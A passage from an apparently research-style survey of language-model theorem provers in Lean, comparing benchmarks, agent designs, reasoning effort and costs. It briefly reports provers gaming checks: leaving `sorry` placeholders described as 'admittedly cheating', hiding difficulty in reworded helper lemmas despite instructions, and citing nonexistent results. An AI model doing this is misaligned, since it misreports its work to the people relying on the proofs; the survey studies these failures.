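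The test would also need harder problems. Seed-Prover, which combines long reasoning with heavy use of Lean's feedback, had already reached 99.6% on miniF2F by 2025, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems. If long reasoning has an advantage over search, it is most likely to appear on problems where finding a plan is difficult, like those in PutnamBench, where reasoning gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 its largest relative gain. However, Xin and colleagues give no PutnamBench score for BFS-Prover-V2, and Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof isn't strong enough for it.

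Researchers are still developing search-based provers. *Reap* (2026) takes its main inspiration from AlphaProof but uses a lightweight model. Others are trying to combine the two designs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) keeps the tree of partial proofs but replaces the scoring formula with a language model that proposes the next strategy based on the state of the search.

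## Studies of what the reasoning text contains

Scores measure whether a prover succeeds, but not whether its reasoning is sound. A failed attempt may contain a correct argument but misname a theorem, or its argument may be hopeless from the start. Longer mathematical reasoning could help in the second case, but probably not in the first. Telling the two apart requires reading the reasoning text.

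### Marking the argument and the code separately

Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, did this for problems in abstract and commutative algebra. Their benchmark has three levels:

- FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises. One is to show that if aᵐ = bᵐ and aⁿ = bⁿ in an integral domain, with m and n coprime, then a = b.
- FATE-H has 100 problems from honours and graduate courses, such as proving that sin 1° is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.
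- FATE-X has 100 problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. One asks for two rings R and S that aren't isomorphic although R[x] and S[x] are. For 38 of the problems, Mathlib lacked some of the definitions.

PhD students and postdocs in algebra, with about half an hour per problem, solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they tried and 21% of the FATE-X ones.

Eight models made 64 attempts at each problem in Lean, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Every model with visible reasoning first worked out a full proof in ordinary language and then translated it into Lean. For four of these models, algebraists also graded one informal proof per problem. They ignored the Lean code and looked for the model's final argument, piecing it together from the whole text if necessary.

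| Model | FATE-H, informal (1 attempt) | FATE-H, Lean (64 attempts) | FATE-X, informal (1 attempt) | FATE-X, Lean (64 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The gap between informal and Lean scores is even larger than it looks, because the models had 64 attempts at each Lean proof and only one at each informal proof. With a single attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proves 0.4% of FATE-H in Lean, about a hundredth of its informal score. DeepSeek-R1 is by far the best at mathematical reasoning, yet all 6,400 of its Lean attempts at FATE-H failed. Better reasoning would evidently have improved these Lean scores little unless the models also got better at writing Lean.

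Informal proofs can be far more accurate than formal ones even when the problems aren't advanced. On FATE-M, DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were correct 94.7% of the time, while a single Lean attempt succeeded 7.4% of the time.

The informal marks aren't perfectly reliable. One published example of a false claim, that an Artinian local ring is Gorenstein if its socle has dimension 1, is actually a standard theorem. Every output that Jiang and colleagues checked on that problem made this claim, so they may have marked some valid proofs as wrong. A few such mistakes would still leave most of the gap.

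### Where correct arguments go wrong

Lean specialists then went through the FATE-H attempts in which the informal proof was right and the code was wrong, and counted how many contained each kind of error:

| Error | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (39 attempts) | DeepSeek-R1 (71 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib theorems | 35 | 70 |
| Misunderstanding of Lean itself | 36 | 70 |
| Changes to the file's header | Not counted | 63 |
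| Leftover `sorry`, repetition, unmatched brackets and so on | 19 | 18 |
| Code that departs from the argument | 3 | 0 |

Errors in the reasoning text include guessing a theorem's name, expecting a slightly different conclusion from the theorem, and wrongly predicting what a tactic such as `simp` will leave behind. Almost every attempt contained both of the first two. Searching the library or running the compiler resolves these errors more reliably than further thought.

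Fixing these errors might not be enough, however. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave models Lean's error messages for up to three rounds. The messages helped the models fix syntax and other local mistakes, but the revised attempts often failed for other reasons, such as unproved goals or theorems that didn't apply. The counts from FATE therefore show which errors are common, but not how many proofs would work without them.

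The code rarely departed from the argument in the prover's text. In one of the three cases where it did, the text correctly derives the result about sin 1° from the fact that a certain complex number is a root of unity, but the code relies on the false claim that the real numbers are finite-dimensional over the rationals.

Writing Lean also takes a lot of text. On FATE-H, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 10,600 tokens when asked for only an informal proof and 17,300 when asked for Lean. On FATE-M, the figures were 3,800 and 10,700. The formal task added nearly 7,000 tokens at both levels, but the model proved none of the FATE-H problems in Lean.

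Asking for a formal proof may also make the model's mathematics worse. On FATE-X, DeepSeek-R1's informal accuracy was 43% with an ordinary prompt, 39% when the prompt gave the statement in Lean but asked for an informal proof, and 33% when it asked for Lean code. The last drop, of six points, could easily be chance with one attempt at each of 100 problems, though Jiang and colleagues call it significant. Telling the model to write the informal proof first made little difference (32%), presumably because it already did so.

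### Reflection that doesn't fix anything

DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, but DeepSeek-V3 isn't a long-reasoning model. On FATE-H, DeepSeek-V3's informal arguments were right 40% of the time, about the same as the prover's 39% and far below DeepSeek-R1's 71%. The prover writes much more detail than DeepSeek-V3, but the extra detail doesn't seem to improve its mathematics.

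Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "effective reflection", meaning finding a flaw, working out its cause and repairing it. In one attempt to prove that no group of order 56 is simple, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 starts with a counting argument that would work. It switches to a slightly different count, declares that wrong, tries a group action argument that contains a counting error, and returns to the first idea. It often uses phrases like "a better way", but it changes direction without addressing any particular mistake. Counting words such as "wait" and "check", as the DeepSeek-R1 developers did, would credit the prover with reflection here.

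This fits the prover's training, which began with examples of planning and left any backtracking to develop during reinforcement learning. But part of the difference may arise because DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was prompted to write a proof plan and so left some details for the code, which the markers ignored.

*Kimina-Prover Preview* reports a similar problem. The model's reflections during reinforcement learning were often repetitive or meaningless before its developers mixed reasoning about ordinary mathematics into the training data. The model improved with this mixture, which is some evidence that the quality of reflection matters, although the added data may also have taught it more mathematics.

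FATE includes some reasoning text that is plainly unhelpful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 once filled a proof with `sorry` and described this as "admittedly cheating". On another problem, it misread Mathlib's definition of the height of an ideal, reached a contradiction, and attributed the contradiction to the problem. DeepSeek-R1's longer arguments can fail more subtly. While trying to show that no group of order 1785 is simple, the model derived a fact that held in one of eight cases and later used it as if it held in all of them.

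### Should one model reason and another translate?

Since DeepSeek-R1 is better at the mathematics and the provers are better at Lean, Jiang and colleagues suggest using one model to write informal proofs and another to formalise them. This seems sensible, but one of their own examples shows that formalising a proof can also help correct it. In another part of its work on order 1785, DeepSeek-R1 miscounted the elements of the group by leaving out those of composite order, and corrected the argument only after trying to state the count in Lean. A split system would need a way to send such errors back to the model that writes the informal proofs.

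*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that, in tests on 303 logical reasoning problems, separating formalisation from proof moved unfaithful translations to a different stage without eliminating them. Unfaithful translation is mostly a danger when a model also translates the theorem's statement. In FATE, people wrote the statements and a program checked that the model hadn't changed them, so a translator could waste an attempt but couldn't substitute an easier theorem.

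### How much of the gap remained in 2026

Kimina's developers had found the same kind of gap on much easier problems in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini each proved at most two of miniF2F's 15 AIME problems in Lean, although they could solve them all informally. Kimina-Prover itself proved seven with 32 attempts and 13 with 8,192. Comparing Lean proofs with informal answers exaggerates the problem of translation, however, because a model can get an AIME answer right without a valid proof. FATE avoids this by grading the informal proofs.

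Newer general models could still be much worse at writing Lean proofs without tools than at answering mathematical questions. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on university problems from 13 areas of mathematics. It proved 10.6% of them in Lean, but correctly answered 64.2% of those that could be turned into questions asking for a number or formula instead of a proof. The same model scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO at its highest effort setting, so weak mathematics is unlikely to be the main reason for its low Lean score.

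Tools help a lot. GPT-5.4 alone proved roughly 34 problems, and Codex, an agent running the same model, proved 21 others. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's contained a chain of three or more intermediate results. Codex apparently gained most from finding the right Mathlib theorem or a simpler way to express an argument.

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from agents that translate a given proof. On RLMEval, a benchmark for this task, *Turing Agent* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.66% in one attempt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 86.69% for the coding agent Claude Code. Translating statements was harder. On a set of theorems from theoretical computer science, 99.3% of Turing Agent's translations compiled but only 61.5% counted as successful, since a statement can compile and still have the wrong meaning.

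These problems differ from FATE's, and agents can correct their mistakes before anyone scores them. FATE-H still seems to be hard for agents on a small budget. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on all 100 problems with a limit of $1 each, and a full run cost between $90 and $98 depending on the search tool. The agent must have spent most of its dollar on nearly every problem, which would be surprising if many of them were easy. Answering the question properly would require marking both stages again with current models.

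### When the proof ignores the plan

While training DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues noticed that the structure of the proofs often differed from the plan in the reasoning. The model would list lemmas and then leave some of them out of the proof. They therefore added a consistency reward early in reinforcement learning. It penalised a proof unless it included every planned lemma as a `have` statement. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps.

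The improvement suggests that the plans were worth following, which reading them could not show. But Ren and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, and the finished prover follows its plans partly because of this reward. Kimina-Prover's proofs also match its reasoning partly because of training, which required most of the final code to appear in the reasoning first. Agreement enforced by training is weak evidence that the reasoning text produced the proof.

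Following the informal argument isn't always a good idea either. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* points out that some school problems have simpler proofs in Lean than on paper. For example, if a number theory problem limits a variable to a small range, a person may look for a clever property, while Lean can check every case. The system's prompt tells the model to ignore the informal proof for such problems.

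### Reasoning outside the reasoning text

A prover can also reason without a separate reasoning text. In direct mode, the 671B DeepSeek prover adds comments to its code, which may be one reason its direct proofs are longer than the 7B model's. Ren and colleagues suggest that large models may have internalized some of the intermediate steps. But the comments are written text, so they are closer to a short chain of thought than to unwritten reasoning. Removing them and checking whether the model still finds the proofs would show whether they help the model find proofs.

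Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models get better at reasoning without visible text as their underlying ability to predict text improves.

In FATE, o3's visible output went straight to Lean code. But OpenAI doesn't show o3's reasoning to users, so the model may have written a full informal proof that the researchers couldn't see.

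### Changing the text to see what happens

Reading a trace can show that an argument is correct and that the proof matches it, but not that the model needed the argument to write the proof. The invented trace for 2 ∣ n(n + 1) near the start names a Mathlib theorem that the proof then uses. The proof generated without a trace was identical, so the model might have already known the theorem before the reasoning named it.

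An intervention study tests this by changing the text and having the model write the proof again. There are several ways to do it:

- Truncation stops the reasoning partway through. If the proof already works after a quarter of the text, the rest was unnecessary for that problem.
- Corruption changes a step, for example by swapping a lemma for a false one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses corruptions that still read naturally but break the logic, in work outside formal proof. If the proof doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.
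- Replacement gives the model somebody else's reasoning about the same theorem.

Experiments that truncate, corrupt or replace a model's reasoning are stronger evidence than traces because the model and the theorem stay the same and only the text differs. Lean would make the results easy to score, but no known study has run such experiments on a specialised prover's own reasoning.

The closest experiments are cruder. Ma and colleagues replaced a general model's whole reasoning text with one sentence and found little change in its Lean scores, whereas He and colleagues found that filler text greatly reduced a similar-sized model's accuracy on AIME questions. Switching off DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reasoning removes all of it, so the result can't show which parts mattered.

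Yuan and colleagues instead added a hint to the prompt, naming the most useful theorem or idea for each problem, and then asked models for a Lean proof. The hints helped DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but made two early Goedel provers substantially worse. Those provers had scored about 20% when asked to pick the useful idea from five options, which is no better than guessing. They may have been unable to interpret the hints, so the result provides little evidence about provers that reason at length.

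Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, instead changed the problems, replacing names such as `add` and `succ` with random strings in 68 basic theorems about natural numbers. Every model took longer to respond. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o also became less accurate, while DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant drop. This suggests that reasoning models can work from the definitions when familiar names are missing. But the models differ in many other ways, and with only five runs each, the test could have missed a modest decline.

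Yuan and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they rewrote 30 problems to look different but use the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in rewritten form. For DeepSeek-R1, the counts were four and zero. However, some rewritten versions may be harder in Lean. One replaces an explicit description of a triangle with "the smallest convex set" containing its corners, so the prover has to handle an extra definition.

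For FATE, the most useful intervention would be to give DeepSeek-Prover-V2 the 71 correct arguments that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for FATE-H. If it then proved many more of the theorems, its own mathematical reasoning would be the limitation. If it still proved only two or three, the limitation would be its ability to write Lean, and a longer chain of thought about the mathematics would be a poor use of tokens.

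## Results from agents, competitions and open problems

If a model struggles to write valid Lean, an obvious remedy is to let it run Lean while it works. The strongest systems of 2026 are agents that do this, and they have moved on from olympiad problems to previously unsolved ones. Most of their results are better evidence of what AI can now prove than of how much long reasoning helps, because few teams have varied the reasoning while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

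### The loop that most agents run

The details differ, but most of these systems repeat some version of the same steps:

1. The model works out a plan in ordinary language, often a list of lemmas that together give the theorem.
2. It writes the lemmas as Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and derives the theorem from them. Lean can check this part before anyone has proved the lemmas.
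3. It tries to prove each lemma, compiles the result, reads the errors and edits the code.
4. If a lemma resists, the model splits it into smaller ones or changes the plan.
5. The system keeps the lemmas it has proved, so later attempts can build on them.

The system in *Goedel-Architect* stores its plan as a graph of lemmas and can rewrite it up to 16 times per problem on PutnamBench. When the prover gives up on a lemma, it has to write a diagnosis for the next version of the plan. One lemma for a 1985 Putnam problem was that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots must have more than two nonzero coefficients.

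The prover used up its budget on low-level rewriting and never reached the main argument, but its diagnosis included that argument in words. With at most two nonzero coefficients, the polynomial is x⁵ or x⁵ + axᵏ. Zero is a repeated root of x⁵, and also of x⁵ + axᵏ if k is at least 2. That leaves x⁵ + a, which has at most one integer root, and x⁵ + ax, which has at most three. In the next plan, each case was a separate lemma, and the prover proved them all.

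Lean can also show that a plan is wrong. On 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, the prover formally disproved at least one lemma in the plan. One lemma claimed that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function f satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b) must be a power function. The constant function 0 is a counterexample, so the next plan included the condition f(1) = 1. A model working without Lean might have built a long argument on the false lemma.

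Some provers call the compiler as part of their reasoning. LongCat-Flash-Prover can call Lean as it reasons, and Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). The reasoning text then includes Lean's output as well as the model's predictions. For example, a model can run `omega` to check whether it closes a goal.

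LongCat-Flash-Prover solves 41.5% of PutnamBench with 118 attempts, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solves 87.9% using up to ten GPU-days per problem. The 671B DeepSeek prover solved about 7% with 1,024 attempts. But these systems mix reasoning and feedback so closely that we can't tell from their scores how much each contributes.

### How much comes from feedback

The *Goedel-Architect* team ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in three ways:

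| Setup | miniF2F | PutnamBench (200 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs in one go, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| With the compiler and library search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| Full system, one run with up to 8 new plans | 99.2% | 76.0% |

Tool access accounts for most of the improvement on PutnamBench, and planning adds a good deal more. Planning also reduces token use. The full system reached 50% at roughly 7 million tokens per problem, while the tool-using model without planning needed several times as many for a similar score.

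Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a much simpler agent, AxProverBase, and added its parts one at a time. Without tools or feedback, the general models they tested solved around 5% of 100 PutnamBench problems in 20 attempts. Showing Claude Opus 4.5 its last failed proof and Lean's errors produced the largest gain. Letting it keep notes on what it had learned produced the second largest, and adding library search the third. The complete agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run of up to 50 rounds.

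The largest improvement comes from *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. The test set was 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, that Lean experts had formalised by hand. The agent solved 42 of them (70%) in two runs. Kung and colleagues put the baseline for general models at under 10%, which seems slightly too low, because Gemini solved seven problems (11.7%) when given 128 one-shot attempts at each. A single attempt succeeded only 2.4% of the time on average.

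Giving Gemini a correct proof in ordinary language barely helped. It still solved only seven problems in 128 attempts, and its average success rate on the advanced half rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Longer thinking about the mathematics would therefore have helped it little in this setting, which agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found on FATE.

Kung and colleagues found that feedback helped Gemini on the 30 basic problems. It solved 11 when it could revise a single attempt up to 20 times using Lean's errors, compared with 6 when it made 128 fresh attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 3 with fresh attempts and 2 with revision. That difference is probably noise, but the prover clearly gained much less from revision than Gemini did. Its own self-correction mode has only two rounds of revision, so 20 may be far outside what it learned to do.

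Feedback also matters for filling gaps in proofs from real Lean projects. In *SorryDB*, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected gaps that people had left in 78 public projects and tested provers on 1,000 of the most recent. With one attempt, Gemini 3 Pro filled 11.0% of the gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8% and GPT-5.2 filled 6.2%. A fixed list of standard tactics, with no language model, filled 8.4%.

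Gemini 3 Pro reached 20.5% with 32 attempts, but an agent running the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did best. Letson and colleagues call feedback the dominant factor. Many of these gaps depend on the project's own definitions, which a model can't work out by thinking and may never have seen in training.

Agents have also greatly improved results on FATE-X, where the four models that Jiang and colleagues graded proved none of the 100 problems in Lean. AxProverBase proved 24, and the agent in *h1* proved 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents run much newer models, so the increase can't all be due to feedback. But results also differed between agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding agent Claude Code proved 63 problems with its ordinary tools and 73 with h1's Lean tools and prompt, while h1 itself proved 83. One reason for the gap between 73 and 83 is that Claude Code could give up after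 a rejected proof, while h1 starts another round automatically.

### What more reasoning adds inside the loop

Reasoning still helps when an agent receives feedback. In the most direct test so far, the h1 team ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 PutnamBench problems at different reasoning efforts, with the rest of the agent unchanged. It solved 89 problems at an average cost of $20.63 with low effort, and 99 at an average of $5.34 with high effort.

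More reasoning per turn therefore solved more problems and was almost four times cheaper. The high-effort runs needed far fewer compilations and left fewer problems unsolved. Unsolved problems are expensive because h1 keeps working on each one until it succeeds or runs out of budget. The difference of ten problems is unlikely to be chance. But the low-effort runs still included some reasoning, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do without any.

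Requena and colleagues found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5. Raising its reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per call improved the score as much as doubling the number of rounds, at a significantly lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, stopped improving at about 10,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well at low and high effort.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the large effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1. The two results come from different models, and AxProverBase may also have wasted some of Gemini's extra reasoning. A third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors with AxProverBase came from invalid library imports, which can't occur in h1 because it supplies the imports. But bad imports can't be the full explanation, because they made up an even larger share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, and that model did gain from more reasoning.

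*Goedel-Architect* prompts its model to rely on the compiler and not on silent reasoning. These experiments make that instruction look questionable as general advice, though it may suit DeepSeek-V4-Flash or stop a model from using up its budget before it has compiled anything. No one has published a comparison with the same system run without the instruction. The system's settings also leave plenty of room for reasoning, with a limit of 65,536 tokens for proving a lemma and 262,144 for writing a plan.

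Extra mathematical reasoning does seem to help with planning. *Goedel-Architect* tests this on nine competition problems that its system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. When given a proof in ordinary language, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, to base its plan on, the system solved all nine, succeeding one to four times on each over a similar number of runs.

The perfect score is partly due to the choice of problems, since the nine exclude ones that the system never solved, such as A5 from the 2025 Putnam. Gemini is also a stronger model than the one running the system, so the proofs added outside ability as well as extra reasoning. Even so, going from no successes to at least one on every problem is a substantial effect.

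Kung and colleagues, by contrast, found that a correct informal proof hardly helped. The results probably differ because the model here could run its Lean code and fix the errors. A model that has to write all the Lean in one go fails on the code, whatever plan it has. Once it can run and fix the code, a bad plan becomes the main obstacle, so a good one helps much more.

### Judging whether a plan makes progress

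Lean can check that a theorem follows from a set of lemmas, but not whether the lemmas are easier to prove. In one of LEAP's failed runs, the agent unfolded the definitions in a goal to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back to get a "new" lemma identical to the goal. Each step was logically valid, and the agent repeated this decomposition until it ran out of budget.

LEAP normally prevents this with a reviewer, a language model that reads each proposed plan and rejects those that don't simplify the problem. Kung and colleagues tested the agent with and without the reviewer on problem A5 from the 2025 Putnam. The full agent needed two runs to solve it, and the agent without the reviewer failed in all eight of its runs. This is only one problem, chosen because it was hard, but it is a good example of a job that compiler feedback can't do.

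LEAP stores its work as a graph of goals and plans. A goal is proved once one of its plans succeeds, and a plan succeeds only if all of its lemmas are proved. If two plans call for the same lemma, they share one node and the agent proves it once. In another experiment, a version that used a tree, with no sharing between branches, solved 34 of the 60 problems, compared with 42 for the full version. DreamProver, which also has a library of reusable lemmas, used far fewer tokens than Goedel-Prover-V2, though it runs on a different model.

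None of these experiments removes the informal argument that LEAP writes before each piece of Lean, so they measure the scaffolding around the reasoning.

Scaffolding may matter less as models improve. The agent in *h1* has no planning stage, graph or reviewer of plans. The model edits one file, gets Lean's feedback after every edit, and can introduce lemmas but doesn't have to. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent solved 598 PutnamBench problems in one run each. *Goedel-Architect* solved 597 with the same model in four runs that also used informal proofs.

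The h1 team concludes that researchers should try a strong model in a simple loop before designing a workflow for it. That seems sensible, and it suggests that a capable model can do much of the planning in its own reasoning, while other systems do it in separate stages. However, h1 also relies on some design, since its score fell to 554 without the step that summarises each failed round for the next.

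### Open Erdős problems

Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than a thousand problems, many of them in combinatorics and number theory. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 of these problems that were open and had been stated in Lean. The agent solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The team also tried 492 conjectures about integer sequences and proved 44.

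The basic agent runs in a loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons, edits the Lean file and compiles it, and if an episode ends without a proof, it leaves a comment about what it learned for the next episode. The full version can also send individual lemmas to AlphaProof, DeepMind's search-based prover. It keeps a population of partial proofs, which other models rate for plausibility, and continues mostly from the promising ones.

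One run on problem 125 shows what each part does. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density. Roughly, this means that for every large enough N, the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

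The model reasoned for about five minutes, concluded that the answer was no, and wrote a sketch with several lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one. The model reasoned for another minute and a half, concluded that the remaining lemma was too big, and broke it up using the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest.

The team searched with the full agent and afterwards tried the basic agent on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine. They compared costs on six of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four. On problem 125, the full agent succeeded in half of its runs, while the basic agent's solve rate was only 10% even with ten attempts grouped together.

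This comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved. The comparison can't show how many of the 353 problems the basic agent would have solved if it had been run first, or whether it would have solved any that the full agent missed.

AlphaProof on its own and the basic loop with two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine problems, so search and feedback were not enough without a strong model to direct them. This fits the view that reasoning is essential here, but a larger model has also learned more mathematics and more Lean. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on these problems at several effort levels would be a better test of the role of reasoning.

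Tsoukalas and colleagues also read the best partial proofs for a sample of the problems the agent failed to solve. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, and left a `sorry` there, much as LEAP did without its reviewer. Telling it not to do this didn't stop it. In other cases it relied on unproved lemmas that it described as known results from the literature, but those results turned out not to exist.

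The inference cost was a few hundred dollars for each solved problem. This excludes the 344 failures, on which the agent could work for up to 3,000 episodes. If every problem had cost $300, the whole search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The dollar figures also exclude AlphaProof's computing, which the team estimates at $60 per problem.

LEAP, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, has since also proved all nine theorems, and h1, using GPT-5.6 Sol, has settled eight other open problems out of the 236 it tried.

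### One long attempt or several shorter ones

The choice between sequential and parallel spending also arises with agents, on a much larger scale. The h1 team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 attempts at each of six Erdős problems and varied the budget per attempt. On the five problems that all the compared systems had solved at least once, single attempts reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Reaching the same rate with groups of three shorter attempts cost $202. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than any single attempt.

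All 16 attempts at the sixth problem, number 125, ended because Lean timed out. Leaving this problem out of the average makes h1 look better relative to DeepMind's full agent, but matters less when comparing h1's long attempts with its short ones.

A long attempt of this kind is not one long chain of thought, because h1 regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. Frequent summaries throw away useful context, but rare ones also do harm:

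| Turns between summaries | PutnamBench (100 problems, Gemini 3 Flash) | FATE-X (100 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

The decline at 200 turns resembles what Metel and colleagues found in ordinary mathematics, where models did better when most of their earlier attempts were no longer in memory. An agent can evidently benefit from hours of sequential work, as long as it doesn't have to keep rereading all of it.

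The model also has to keep trying. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt limited to $150. The detailed instructions describe the tools, set rules against cheating, and tell the model not to give up just because a problem is famous or unsolved. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these instructions.

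An agent could also decide during a run whether to continue. The one in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses its failed attempts to estimate what another try would cost and how likely it is to help, then either continues or starts again with a new breakdown of the problem. On part of PutnamBench, this cut costs by 28.2% on average compared with a fixed number of steps and solved more problems.

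### What the proofs cost

Costs on PutnamBench vary enormously. These averages include the problems that each system failed to solve:

| System | Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | $12.60 |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | $0.44 |
| Goedel-Architect, four runs with informal proofs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro | 88.8% | $1.47 |
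| h1, one run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| h1, one run | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | $6.32 |
| h1, with retries on two problems | GPT-5.5 | 100% | $17.86 |

Much of the variation in cost reflects what companies charge for their models. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that runs an open model, reports only $0.17 per PutnamBench problem in token charges. Dollar cost is therefore a poor way to compare how much computation different models use, although it works well for comparing two agents that run the same model.

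The single *Goedel-Architect* run cost $294, averaging $0.21 per solved problem and $1.14 per unsolved one. The quarter of the problems that it failed to solve therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost.

For competition problems there are also bills in minutes and tokens. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, and LEAP both proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and Kung and colleagues list what each one took:

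| Problem | AxiomProver, minutes | AxiomProver, tokens | LEAP, minutes | LEAP, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 million | 13 | 0.14 million |
| A2 | 185 | 6 million | 59 | 1.4 million |
| A3 | 165 | 8 million | 34 | 0.36 million |
| A4 | 107 | 8 million | 61 | 1 million |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 million | 122 | 10 million |
| A6 | 259 | 16 million | 90 | 0.24 million |
| B1 | 270 | 7 million | 113 | 4.8 million |
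| B2 | 65 | 2 million | 33 | 0.98 million |
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 million | 70 | 1.3 million |
| B4 | 112 | 0.25 million | 61 | 1.4 million |
| B5 | 354 | 18 million | 61 | 1.5 million |
| B6 | 494 | 21 million | 105 | 2.9 million |
| Total | 2,682 | 105 million | 822 | about 28 million |

Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own proved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. Kung and colleagues warn that the systems use different models and count tokens differently, so the totals, which seem to favour LEAP, are not directly comparable. Even within one system, token use isn't proportional to time. LEAP spent 90 minutes on A6 and 122 on A5, yet used about 40 times as many tokens on A5.

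The totals also don't separate the tokens a model writes from those it reads. This distinction matters far more for agents than for provers that write a proof in one go, because an agent rereads its file and its history at every turn. Providers store this text in a cache and charge much less for it, sometimes a hundredth of the price of a written token.

With Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems, *h1* solved 69 at an average cost of $9.00 per problem, while AxProverBase solved 18 at $17.39. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, h1 read an average of 23.1 million tokens and wrote 0.63 million, while AxProverBase read 4.2 million and wrote 6 million. So h1 used more than twice as many tokens, but about three-quarters of its tokens were reread from the cache at a lower price.

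AxProverBase writes so much because it rewrites the whole proof after every error, while h1 edits the part that failed. On a 1972 Putnam problem, AxProverBase ran 287 builds at a cost of $20, and most of them failed because of bad imports or syntax. h1 finished the problem with 20 small edits for $0.15. The cost figures for both systems are unusually detailed, but they don't show how much of the output was reasoning and how much was Lean code, so the cost of the reasoning alone is unknown.

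### Proofs found in words and formalised later

Some agents, such as DeepMind's, work in Lean from the start. Another approach is to let a model find a proof in ordinary language and formalise it afterwards. A well-documented example is Erdős problem 1051, about when certain infinite sums are irrational. An agent called Aletheia, based on a version of Gemini, solved the main case in ordinary language. *LeanMarathon* (2026) then turned the resulting research paper into a Lean proof of 8,513 lines. The LeanMarathon system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems.

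This divides the work much as Jiang and colleagues suggested after testing models on FATE, and it gives long informal reasoning a clear role in discovery. However, most informal proofs of open problems have been bad. In the DeepMind project that produced the solution to problem 1051, experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% meaningfully correct. Trying to formalise all 200 would have wasted much effort on proofs that could not be fixed.

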